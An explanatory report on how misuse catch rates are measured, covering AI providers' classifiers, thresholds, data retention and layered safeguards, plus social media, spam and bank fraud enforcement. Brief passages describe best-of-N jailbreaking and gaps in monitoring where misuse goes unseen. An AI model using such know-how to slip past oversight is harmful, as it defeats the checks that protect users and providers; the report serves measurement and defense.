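# Partial enforcement rates and what they imply for AI misuse safeguards

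## What is a catch rate, and how do AI providers catch misuse?

Companies that offer large language models, such as Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT), publish rules on how people may use them. The rules forbid uses such as writing malware, running scams, building weapons and producing sexual material about children. To enforce the rules, the companies scan conversations with automated detectors, have staff investigate suspicious cases, and can close accounts. Some misuse gets past these safeguards, and the companies' published figures rarely show how much.

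Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), for example, lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. If all of them belonged to people misusing the model, and such people held 12 million accounts in total, Anthropic caught 95 percent of those accounts. If they held 100 million, it caught 11 percent. The page does not give the total number of accounts held by people misusing the model, and Anthropic has no simple way to look it up, because an account that misuses Claude without setting off a detector looks like any other in the records. Counting every ban as caught misuse also overstates the catch rate, because Anthropic bans people for other reasons, such as signing up from a place it does not serve, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

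Changes in the count do not help much either. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a rise in social media takedowns can mean more violations, stricter enforcement or a new policy.

### The basic rates

Most detection relies on a classifier, a model that scores a request, a response or a whole conversation for a given kind of harm. When the score passes a set threshold, the system acts: it blocks the answer, say, or sends the conversation to a reviewer. A true positive (TP) is a real violation that the system acts on, and a false negative (FN) is one it lets through. A false positive (FP) is a harmless case that the system acts on by mistake, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless case it leaves alone. Four rates follow from these counts:

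- Catch rate, or recall = TP / (TP + FN): the share of all real violations that the system detects and acts on.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP): the share of flagged or punished cases that really were violations.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN): the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN): the share of all traffic that is violating.

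Precision, catch rate and accuracy can differ widely for the same system. Wei and colleagues ran a crude keyword filter over 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, with a precision of 58 percent and a catch rate of 33 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all comments it sorted correctly, was still nearly 95 percent, because most comments were harmless and the filter left most of those alone. A filter that removed nothing would have scored 94 percent. The EU's Digital Services Act asks platforms for "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define the term, and Wei and colleagues fear this will let platforms pick whichever figure makes them look best.

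Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because the provider can reread a sample of what it flagged. The catch rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the false negatives, which are scattered through everything the system let pass. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), distinguishes confirmed misses, which a platform can count, from total misses, which it cannot observe. Confirmed misses are violations the platform first let pass and later accepted as violations, typically after somebody reported them. They give an upper bound on the catch rate but no lower bound. A provider that caught 900 cases and knows of 100 misses has a catch rate of at most 90 percent, but the true rate could be as low as 9 percent if most of its misses were never confirmed.

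Social media companies also publish a number that is easily taken for a catch rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines it this way:

- Proactive rate = content acted on before any user reported it / all content acted on.

Content that the company never found is in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the proactive rate. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. That percentage would be the same however many other scam ads ran undetected. The rate can also rise without any improvement in detection. Meta gives the example of spammers who post 10 million copies of one malicious link, which makes the rate jump if the company spots the link.

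Meta prefers to measure prevalence, for the good reason that it includes harmful content nobody detected or reported (Facebook, 2019). Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, put the prevalence of hate speech at about 5 in every 10,000 views and acknowledged that the proactive rate, by then over 97 percent, did not show what the company missed. But Meta's prevalence figure measures what people saw after the removals. It depends on both how much people posted and how much the company caught, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from it without further numbers.

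### Messages, conversations, accounts, people

All of these rates depend on the unit being counted, and changing the unit can greatly change the result. For example, a fraudster might have five accounts and hold 20 conversations on each, with ten messages per conversation, all of which break the rules. A detector flags 20 of the 1,000 messages. The flagged messages come from 15 of the 100 conversations and four of the five accounts, and the provider closes those four accounts. Its catch rate is 2 percent by message, 15 percent by conversation and 80 percent by account. By person, the rate is 100 percent if one ban counts as a catch, but zero if the provider has to stop the fraudster, because he still has an account. The provider may also have prevented none of the harm, since the model may have answered every question before the bans.

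The unit that matters depends on the misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers people who want a model's help building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a provider could miss most of the messages and still interrupt the project. The company concedes that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough.

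A high catch rate by message can also be worth very little. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If the provider blocks 299 of 300, it has caught 99.7 percent of the messages, but the attacker still gets an answer to the forbidden request.

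### Why rare misuse forces high thresholds

Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that misuse occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations. A million conversations then contain 100 cases of misuse and 999,900 harmless conversations. The table compares a low threshold, which flags anything faintly suspicious, with a high one.

| Per million conversations | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 30% |
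| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.01% |
| Misuse flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Misuse missed | 20 | 70 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 49,995 | about 100 |
| Precision | 0.16% | 23% |

The low threshold would flag more than 600 people for each real case, and no provider could ban accounts on that basis. The high threshold produces few enough false alarms for staff to read through, but it misses 70 out of 100 real cases.

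The general formula, as *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives it in a study of detectors for AI-generated images, is

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the prevalence, r the catch rate and f the false-positive rate. When p is tiny, the false-positive rate has to fall to about p × r before even half of the flags are right. With the 80 percent catch rate above, that means one false alarm in 12,500 harmless conversations. The image study shows how quickly this can spoil a detector: if 1 percent of images are synthetic, one detector reaches a precision of 57 percent, while a combination of several detectors, with a false-positive rate 9.4 times as high, reaches 13 percent.

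A better classifier can improve both the catch rate and the precision, while moving the threshold only trades one for the other. Even a classifier that performs well overall may have no threshold at which both are acceptable. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen unattacked run 88 percent of the time. But when attacks made up 2 percent of runs and the threshold was set to catch 80 percent of them, only 7.6 percent of its alerts were correct. If attacks made up 0.1 percent of runs, the calculated precision would fall to 0.4 percent.

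A provider can also set a lower threshold when a flag has milder consequences. Rosen describes Facebook setting a high threshold for removing posts automatically and taking milder steps, such as showing a post to fewer people, when it is less sure. Anthropic set a low threshold for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a wide "safety margin", in which Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a user with an innocent question gets a weaker answer, which is annoying but much less serious than losing an account. A company can sensibly block requests at a low threshold and ban accounts at a high one, and its catch rate will then be far higher for blocks than for bans.

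A second check can also improve precision. If a slower, more careful classifier rereads the 50,075 conversations flagged at the low threshold, recognizes 90 percent of the misuse among them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it passes on 72 real cases and about 50 false ones. Precision is then 59 percent at a catch rate of 72 percent, much better than either column of the table. This estimate is optimistic, because the harmless conversations that the first classifier wrongly flagged are likely to resemble misuse, such as a security engineer testing her own company's software, and the second classifier will tend to flag them too. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, precision at 2 percent prevalence was 11.7 percent when all the unattacked runs were plainly benign and 3.9 percent when all of them were hard cases.

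Prevalence is hard to measure when misuse is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that for rare violations, the labeler's false alarms affect the estimate more than its misses. If misuse occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations and the model labeling the sample wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, the estimate is about eleven times too high.

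### The layers of defense, and what they leave behind

AI providers use several safeguards rather than a single classifier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, offline detection and the disruption of threats, and Anthropic uses much the same arrangement. Anyone trying to measure the catch rate needs to know what evidence remains when each safeguard fails.

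The first safeguard is the model's own training. Developers teach it to decline harmful requests and to distinguish them from innocent ones that sound similar. For example, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions people who bring up violence because of the news or for a piece of fiction. When the model fails to refuse a harmful request, it answers without triggering an alert, and the exchange is mixed in with ordinary traffic.

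Real-time classifiers check a conversation as it happens. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each a version of Claude specially prompted or tuned to detect a particular kind of harm. A flag can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the response or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response altogether. A separate check for images of child sexual abuse compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with databases of known material. If a classifier misses something, the low score it gave may still be on record. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, by default for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. The company could review the cases that scored just below the threshold, but misuse that scored near zero would be much harder to find.

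Later review of stored conversations can be more thorough, because nobody is waiting for an answer and Anthropic can use slower, more powerful classifiers. It can also find patterns across conversations. Anthropic's systems summarize individual interactions, then analyze the summaries for each account. This helps detect misuse such as automated influence campaigns, where Anthropic notes that the violation may be apparent only across many interactions.

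All of this requires stored conversations, but some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not store their content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing safety checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been trying to fix this. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models, with temporary exceptions for eligible customers; real-time classifiers apply to everyone. Under both companies' newer arrangements, the customer controls the logs and automated systems search them for patterns. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. In Anthropic's version, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the flags go to the customer's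 own staff. Searching the logs probably catches more misuse than checking each request separately, but the provider cannot freely reread the unflagged conversations to find out what its systems missed.

Human investigators review flagged cases and some that no classifier flagged. At Anthropic, they look for unusual spikes in account activity, compare outside reports with the company's data and follow hacker forums. Their mistakes are easier to trace than a classifier's. For its covered models, Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, so there is a record of the review even if the reviewer wrongly cleared the case.

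Warnings and bans come last. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked response as the usual step and a ban as a rare one, for egregious behavior. If a banned person opens a new account, the provider learns that the ban failed only if it can connect the two accounts. A wrongful ban is easier to notice than undetected misuse, because a wrongly banned user can appeal, while someone whose misuse went undetected has little reason to report it.

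Retention rules further skew the evidence toward the cases a provider caught. Anthropic automatically deletes stored conversations with its covered models after 30 days, except those that its safety systems flagged or that it must keep by law. The cases it caught can therefore stay on file, while most of those it missed are gone within a month. A provider that wants to count its misses has to draw its sample before the conversations are deleted.

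## How much rule-breaking do social media platforms catch?

Social media offers more evidence about missed violations than AI chat services do, because other people can see the posts and point out those a platform should have removed. Leaked documents and EU reporting rules have added figures from inside the companies. The figures range from under 1 percent to over 99 percent, with much of the spread arising because the companies counted different things.

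### Facebook's internal estimates

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave many internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some contain employees' estimates of how much hate speech the company caught. In *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, Fox Business reprinted the opening of a Wall Street Journal article on these estimates. Gizmodo published excerpts from an employee's post, and Daily Maverick carried a Bloomberg article that drew on the same leak.

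| Date | Estimated share caught | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | 2% of hate speech, by automatic removal | Views | Fox Business |
| September 2019 | About 2% of hate speech, by "action" of any kind | Hate speech on the platform | Gizmodo |
| March 2021 | 3–5% of hate speech, by automatic removal | Views | Fox Business |
| March 2021 | 0.6% of violence and incitement, by automatic removal | Content | Fox Business |
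| Reported October 2021 | 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan | Hate speech | Daily Maverick |

The two estimates from 2019 are probably the same one, since both come with a prediction, in nearly the same words, that Facebook would struggle to get beyond 10 to 20 percent without a major change in strategy. The units in the table are also less certain than they appear. The Journal gives the 0.6 percent as a share of violating content, while a news story in the AI Incident Database gives it as a share of views.

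A rate by views gives most weight to posts that many people saw. If the employees counted only actual views, it also leaves out posts that Facebook removed before anyone saw them. The share of hateful posts that Facebook removed may therefore be higher than the rate by views.

The senior engineer who wrote the mid-2019 note doubted that Facebook would ever have a model that caught even a majority of harmful content. The post from September 2019 gives some reasons: the rules are complicated, and hate speech is often subtle enough that a reviewer or a classifier can easily miss it or see it where there is none. Facebook also removed posts automatically only when its systems were very sure. In the case of one post by Donald Trump, they were almost 90 percent certain of a violation, which according to Bloomberg was typically enough for automatic removal. (The post stayed up because Facebook left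 decisions about many public figures to its staff.)

Facebook also divided its resources unevenly across languages, spending nearly 60 percent of its hate-speech training time on seven languages, with a quarter of the total on English. This may help explain the very low figure for Afghanistan, where Facebook had 5 million monthly users.

According to an internal Facebook report from August 2020, many of the US users who repeatedly posted hate speech also regularly shared misinformation, and 99 percent of them remained active on the site. Facebook may still have removed some of their posts, so the figure does not measure the share of posts it missed. But Facebook had identified these users well enough to count them, and almost all of them kept their accounts, which suggests that finding offenders was only part of the problem.

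### Meta's reply

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, objected that the low percentages covered only automatic removals. They left out posts the company took down after human review and posts it demoted (showed to fewer people). He added that hate speech made up well under 1 percent of content on the platform and was decreasing. The company declined to tell Bloomberg what share of hate speech it demoted.

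Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, argued more fully that removals are the wrong measure. He said the high threshold for automatic removal protects people who are describing hate speech they suffered or condemning someone else's. Facebook can also demote doubtful posts, send them to a reviewer, or stop recommending the groups and people that regularly post them. These steps reduce how much hate speech people see, but a count of automatic removals doesn't include them. Rosen therefore preferred to judge the company by the prevalence of hate speech, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05 percent of views. He also announced that the accounting firm EY would audit the company's figures.

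The objection is fair in that demotion is an action, so a catch rate should count it. The leaked figures are therefore a lower bound on Facebook's catch rate for hate speech, at least where they cover only automatic removal. But nobody outside the company can say how much higher the true rate was, because Facebook did not disclose the share it demoted. Demotion also had little consequence for a post's author, since the accounts that posted such material went unpunished, according to the Journal.

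Prevalence has its own drawbacks. Facebook has so much traffic that even a low prevalence can mean many views of hate speech. When Facebook first published the measure in 2020, the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, estimated that it could mean as many as 10 billion views of hate speech a week (Fortune, 2020). Facebook replied that nobody should use the measure to make assumptions about the average user's experience. Measured prevalence can also change because reviewers label the sample differently. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent of views in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and procedures.

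Meta's preference for prevalence makes most sense when harm grows with the audience. A hateful post that nobody sees does little damage, so demotion can be nearly as good as removal. But in much AI misuse, the harmful answer may need to reach only the person who asked for it.

### How a 95 percent proactive rate fits with a 5 percent catch rate

In March 2021, the month of the 3–5 percent estimate, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that AI was responsible for more than 95 percent of "the hate speech that we take down". Both figures can be right. Suppose that people post 100,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 5,000 of them, 4,750 that its own systems found and 250 that users reported first:

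- Proactive rate = 4,750 / 5,000 = 95 percent.
- Catch rate = 5,000 / 100,000 = 5 percent.

Prevalence can also be low. If the 95,000 remaining posts get 100 views each, hate speech gets 9.5 million views. Out of 19 billion total views, that is a prevalence of 0.05 percent, the figure Rosen gave.

The proactive rate can rise when enforcement gets worse. If Facebook in this example stopped acting on user reports, it would remove only the 4,750 posts its own systems found. The proactive rate would rise to 100 percent, while the catch rate would fall to 4.75 percent. Something similar seems to have happened in 2019, when Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to the Journal, this made the technology look more successful in Facebook's public statistics than it was.

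Large removal counts don't measure the share of rule-breaking that platforms catch. Facebook removed 22.1 million posts for hate speech in the third quarter of 2020. If that was 5 percent of all hate speech posts, about 420 million others stayed up.

### Recall figures under EU law

Since July 2025, EU rules have required platforms to collect figures for recall. The Digital Services Act itself did not define its "indicators of the accuracy", though it requires the largest platforms to break them down by official EU language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) specifies "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" as the indicators. It gives no formula for any of them and leaves each platform to describe its own method. The wording is confusing because recall also depends on the violations that the system did not remove.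 The regulation also requires a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of all views that went to violating content, which is close to Meta's prevalence.

The largest platforms had to publish their first reports in this format, covering July to December 2025, by the end of February 2026. The European Commission promised in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that the common format would make it easier to compare platforms and check their figures. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results for eight of these platforms. The first three columns of figures below are self-reported, and the last is inferred from them.

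| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
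| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

Taken at face value, YouTube's systems catch practically every bad ad and practically no bad videos or comments, and Facebook's catch half as much as X's. The last column suggests a different explanation. If a platform calculated all three of its figures on the same set of items, they determine what share of those items were violations:

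v = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R × (1/P − 1)),

where v is the share of violations, A the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall. The numerator is the share of all items that the system got wrong. The denominator is the number of errors per violation, first the misses and then the false alarms. For TikTok this gives 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), or about 96 percent.

It is implausible that 96 percent of TikTok uploads broke its rules, so the company must have tested its systems on a much narrower set, most likely content that it had already removed or flagged. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that automation had handled 93.8 percent of violating content without human review and that 97.6 percent of the automated decisions were correct. The table lists the same numbers as recall and precision, so TikTok's "recall" is probably the share of its removals that needed no human review. Like the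 proactive rate, it would leave out every violation that nobody found.

The same pattern holds across the table. The four lowest recall figures, from YouTube's user content, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn, all come with an implied violation share of 7 percent or less, as one would expect from a sample closer to ordinary traffic. Wherever recall is above 90 percent and the share can be calculated, more than half of the items were violations. A platform that tests its classifier mainly on violations it already knows about will tend to get a high recall, because the test leaves out violations that all of its systems missed.

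This calculation is only rough for platforms that averaged the results of several classifiers. Snapchat reported an accuracy of 84 percent, but if its figures came from one classifier tested on a single set of items, its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least 88 percent, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat must therefore have averaged several classifiers' results or used different sets of items for different figures.

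YouTube's figure for user content is harder to explain, though the numbers are consistent with one another. In a million items, there would be about 10,800 violations, and the system would catch 16 of them and raise three false alarms. Trujillo and colleagues do not give a cause. YouTube may have counted everything that human reviewers or other systems removed as a miss for the classifier, or it may have made a mistake. The figure does not mean that 99.85 percent of violating videos stay on YouTube.

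Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the first half of 2025. Its counts of moderated ads exclude most of those that Google blocked before they appeared on YouTube or its other large services. A catch rate calculated from these counts would therefore omit some of the ads that Google successfully blocked.

Facebook's 52 percent covers all kinds of rule-breaking, while the 3–5 percent from 2021 is a share of hate-speech views, so the difference between them does not show a tenfold improvement. More than three quarters of the individual decisions Meta filed in the EU's public database for the same six months concern accounts rather than posts. Closing fake accounts, for example, is a different task from recognizing hate speech, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

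The underlying data may also be unreliable. Platforms should report the same actions in their transparency reports and in the EU database, but YouTube's transparency report listed 30 million actions that it took on user content on its own initiative and under its own rules, while the database listed 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues found similar problems at all eight platforms and advise researchers to use the data cautiously. The reports for the first half of 2026 were due at the end of August under the same regulation, which still lets platforms choose a definition.

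Under the heading "enforcement precision", Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Precision would compare the mistakes with the number of removals, but this figure compares them with everything people posted. Since people produced hundreds of billions of items, 0.1 percent could still mean 200 million or more wrongful removals.

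### Scam advertising at Meta

A low catch rate can also result from a company's choice about when to act. In November 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published an investigation of internal Meta documents on scam advertising (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to a December 2024 document, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's warning systems had flagged.

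Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an ad auction. If the scores are reliable, 900 of every 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90 percent are committing fraud. Meta would ban neither those 900 nor the 100 honest businesses. Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

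Meta often let advertisers keep running ads after catching them breaking its rules. A small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, according to a 2024 document. Some large accounts collected more than 500 strikes without losing access. Meta's catch rate therefore depends on whether a strike without a ban counts as a catch.

According to the documents, Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of them. Staff hoped to reduce this to 75 percent. A rejected report is not recorded as a confirmed miss, so a platform that dismisses most valid reports will seem to have missed very little.

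Some scams did not break Meta's rules. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples, its staff found that only 23 percent violated its policies, while the rest went against "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The latter included offers of 80 percent off a designer brand and advertisements for fake concert tickets. A classifier that enforced Meta's policies perfectly would have allowed more than three quarters of the examples.

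Meta was cautious partly because of money. The company projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. According to one document, in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue.

Stone replied that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he did not provide a corrected figure. He also denied that the 0.15 percent was a hard limit. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but people may also report less when they expect the company to ignore them.

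According to a second investigation, published in December 2025, Meta had calculated that 19 percent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. Meta could evidently catch much more than it usually did.

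After the first article, two US senators urged federal regulators to investigate Meta's income from scam ads, according to Reuters. Meta reported removing 159 million scam ads in 2025. That number cannot be compared with the 15 billion a day, which counts the times users saw scam ads, because a single ad can reach many thousands of people.

### Disputed decisions in Europe

Under the Digital Services Act, people in the EU can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about posts and accounts that platforms removed and posts they refused to remove. From April 2025 to March 2026, the centre reviewed 1,433 posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It judged that 1,006 of them, or 70 percent, broke the platform's own rules.

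| Platform | Refusals reviewed | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 58% |

The title of GCN's *Social media platforms fail to remove 70% of hate speech content* wrongly presents the share of disputed refusals that the centre overturned as a miss rate. The centre reviews only posts that a platform declined to remove, so its total excludes posts that the platform took down. For example, suppose users report 10,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 9,000. People then dispute 100 refusals, 70 of which concern hateful posts and 30 harmless ones. The centre would overturn 70 percent of the disputed refusals, although the platform had removed 90 percent of the hateful posts that users reported.

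The sample could also make platforms look better than they are, because hateful posts that nobody reported are missing too. The people who bring disputes are not typical users. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the centre reviewed about posts left online: digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. These groups know the rules and have an interest in choosing clear violations. A group's choice of cases and the language it works in can both affect the results considerably. The centre sided with digiQ in 84 percent of its cases, which mostly concerned posts in Slovak, and with "NEVER AGAIN" in 64 percent.

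The differences between platforms in the table may therefore partly reflect who complained about what. Who complains also affects the figures for disputes about removals. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52 percent of the removals it reviewed. Its reviewers may be stricter with platforms than the platforms are with themselves, but people who take a dispute to an outside body probably also have stronger cases than the average person who appeals.

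The centre's decisions are still useful as a list of about a thousand likely misses. In every case, somebody had reported the post to the platform, and the platform had left it up. The platforms may not accept that they were wrong. The decisions are not binding, and the centre knows of only a handful that a platform carried out, out of more than 1,000 it issued on the three groups' disputes.

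## How much do spam filters and fraud detection systems catch?

Google claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam. British banks report stopping about 70 percent of unauthorized payment fraud by value, and the United Nations estimates that authorities seize less than 1 percent of illicit money. These percentages measure very different things. Email providers and banks can measure what they miss better than social media platforms can, because people who receive spam or lose money often report it.

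### What Gmail's 99.9 percent means

Google has used different measures to describe Gmail's filtering over the years. Google (2013) wrote that Gmail filtered out "well over 99% of incoming spam", which is a catch rate. Somanchi (2015), a product manager at Google, wrote on the Gmail blog that spam made up less than 0.1 percent of the email in the average inbox, which is the prevalence of spam after filtering. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* quotes a Google employee on "over 99.9% accuracy", and Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of phishing and malware attempts. Google's product page, *Email that keeps your private information safe*, makes the same claim for spam, phishing and malware together.

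These claims are at least consistent with one another. The Google employee quoted by ITPro said that 50 to 70 percent of the messages Gmail receives are spam. If a million messages arrive and half are spam, inboxes receive 500,000 wanted messages. If 0.1 percent of inbox messages are spam, about 500 spam messages also get through, so Gmail has caught 99.9 percent of the spam. If 70 percent of arriving messages are spam, the same inbox percentage implies a catch rate of 99.96 percent.

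Somanchi does not explain how Google counted the spam left in inboxes. If Google relied on users' reports, the count would leave out messages that fooled their recipients, which are the most harmful. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day, so even a 99.9 percent catch rate would let through about 14 million a day.

According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, a new language model "alone blocks 20% more spam than before". A filter that catches 99.9 percent of spam can catch only about 0.1 percent more unless the amount of spam grows. The 20 percent must therefore come from a narrower comparison, such as between one part of the filter and an older version of that part, or reflect a rise in spam or a broader definition of it. Google also reported that users complained of 35 percent fewer scams than a year earlier. If missed spam fell by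 as much, the catch rate would rise only from 99.9 to 99.935 percent, though users would see about a third less spam.

### Independent tests of spam filters

Virus Bulletin, a company that tests security products, regularly sends the same stream of email through competing filters. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports results for eleven products from a 16-day test in May 2026 with 97,781 spam emails, 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters.

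| Product | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine certified products | 99.4–99.99% | 99.5–99.99% | 0% |
| Rspamd Premium | 93.0% | 94.1% | 0.17% |
| Rspamd (open source) | 68.0% | 54.8% | 3.3% |

The results make Google's claim plausible, although Gmail is not among the eleven. They probably overstate the industry's performance somewhat, since half of the products tested took part on condition that their results stayed private. A product's results can also change quickly. Coro Email Security caught 99.9 percent of spam in this test but only 92.8 percent in the previous one, according to Virus Bulletin's March *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026). A filter that wrongly blocks none of 1,177 legitimate emails could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1 in 400.

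The more important limitation is that almost 80 percent of the spam came from Project Honey Pot, which collects email sent to decoy addresses. These addresses receive spam from people who write to millions of addresses, but not from a fraudster who writes only to one company's accountant. The test therefore measures how well filters catch bulk spam and provides much less evidence about targeted attacks.

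### Why bulk spam is easier to catch than targeted phishing

Spammers have to send enormous numbers of messages because so few recipients respond, and this repetition makes spam easy to catch. Suppose a spammer sends a million copies of a message and the filter misses the first 1,000. Some recipients click "Report spam", the filter learns to recognize the message, and it blocks the remaining 999,000. Its catch rate is 99.9 percent, even though it caught none of the first 1,000 copies. If an attacker writes a message for a single person, the filter has no reports of earlier copies to learn from.

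Gmail uses the "Report spam" and "Not spam" buttons to train its filter, according to Somanchi. It also checks the reputation of links and their similarity to known malicious ones, and it briefly holds back less than 0.05 percent of messages for closer analysis. Filters also place little trust in servers that have sent a lot of spam, so spammers have to keep finding new ones.

A careful attacker can send email through an account or service that has a good reputation. Răileanu and Luca describe a fake purchase order sent from a real company's Microsoft 365 account, which the attacker had probably hijacked. The email passed the standard checks that a message comes from the domain it names, and Microsoft's filter rated it as unlikely to be spam. The text was short and businesslike, and the malicious link was inside an attached Word document. Another attacker sent a fake warning about a suspended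 web domain through Jira, Atlassian's widely used program for tracking tasks and customer requests, so the email came from Atlassian's servers.

Virus Bulletin (2012) reported that filters caught phishing less often than other spam, and this is still true of the open-source version of Rspamd. The nine certified products now catch both about equally often. But the 11,004 phishing emails in the test came from the same feeds as the rest of the spam, so most of them were probably bulk mail too. Filters are likely to catch well under 99 percent of phishing emails written for one person, though the test didn't measure this.

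### Unauthorized payment fraud

Banks distinguish unauthorized fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, from scams that trick the account holder into making it. For unauthorized fraud, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives both the amount that banks and card companies prevented and the amount that criminals stole. UK Finance is the trade association of British banks and other financial firms. The share stopped by value is

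share stopped = prevented / (prevented + lost).

| Unauthorized fraud, UK, 2025 | Prevented | Lost | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | £1,333.3m | £594.9m | 69% |
| Online, mobile and telephone banking | £240.2m | £104.4m | 70% |
| Cheques | £107.4m | £4.1m | 96% |
| All | £1,680.9m | £703.4m | 70% |

The same calculation for cards in 2016 gives 61 percent, so the industry has improved slowly. The figure for cheques is less stable. It was 69 percent in 2023, when the sums were much smaller.

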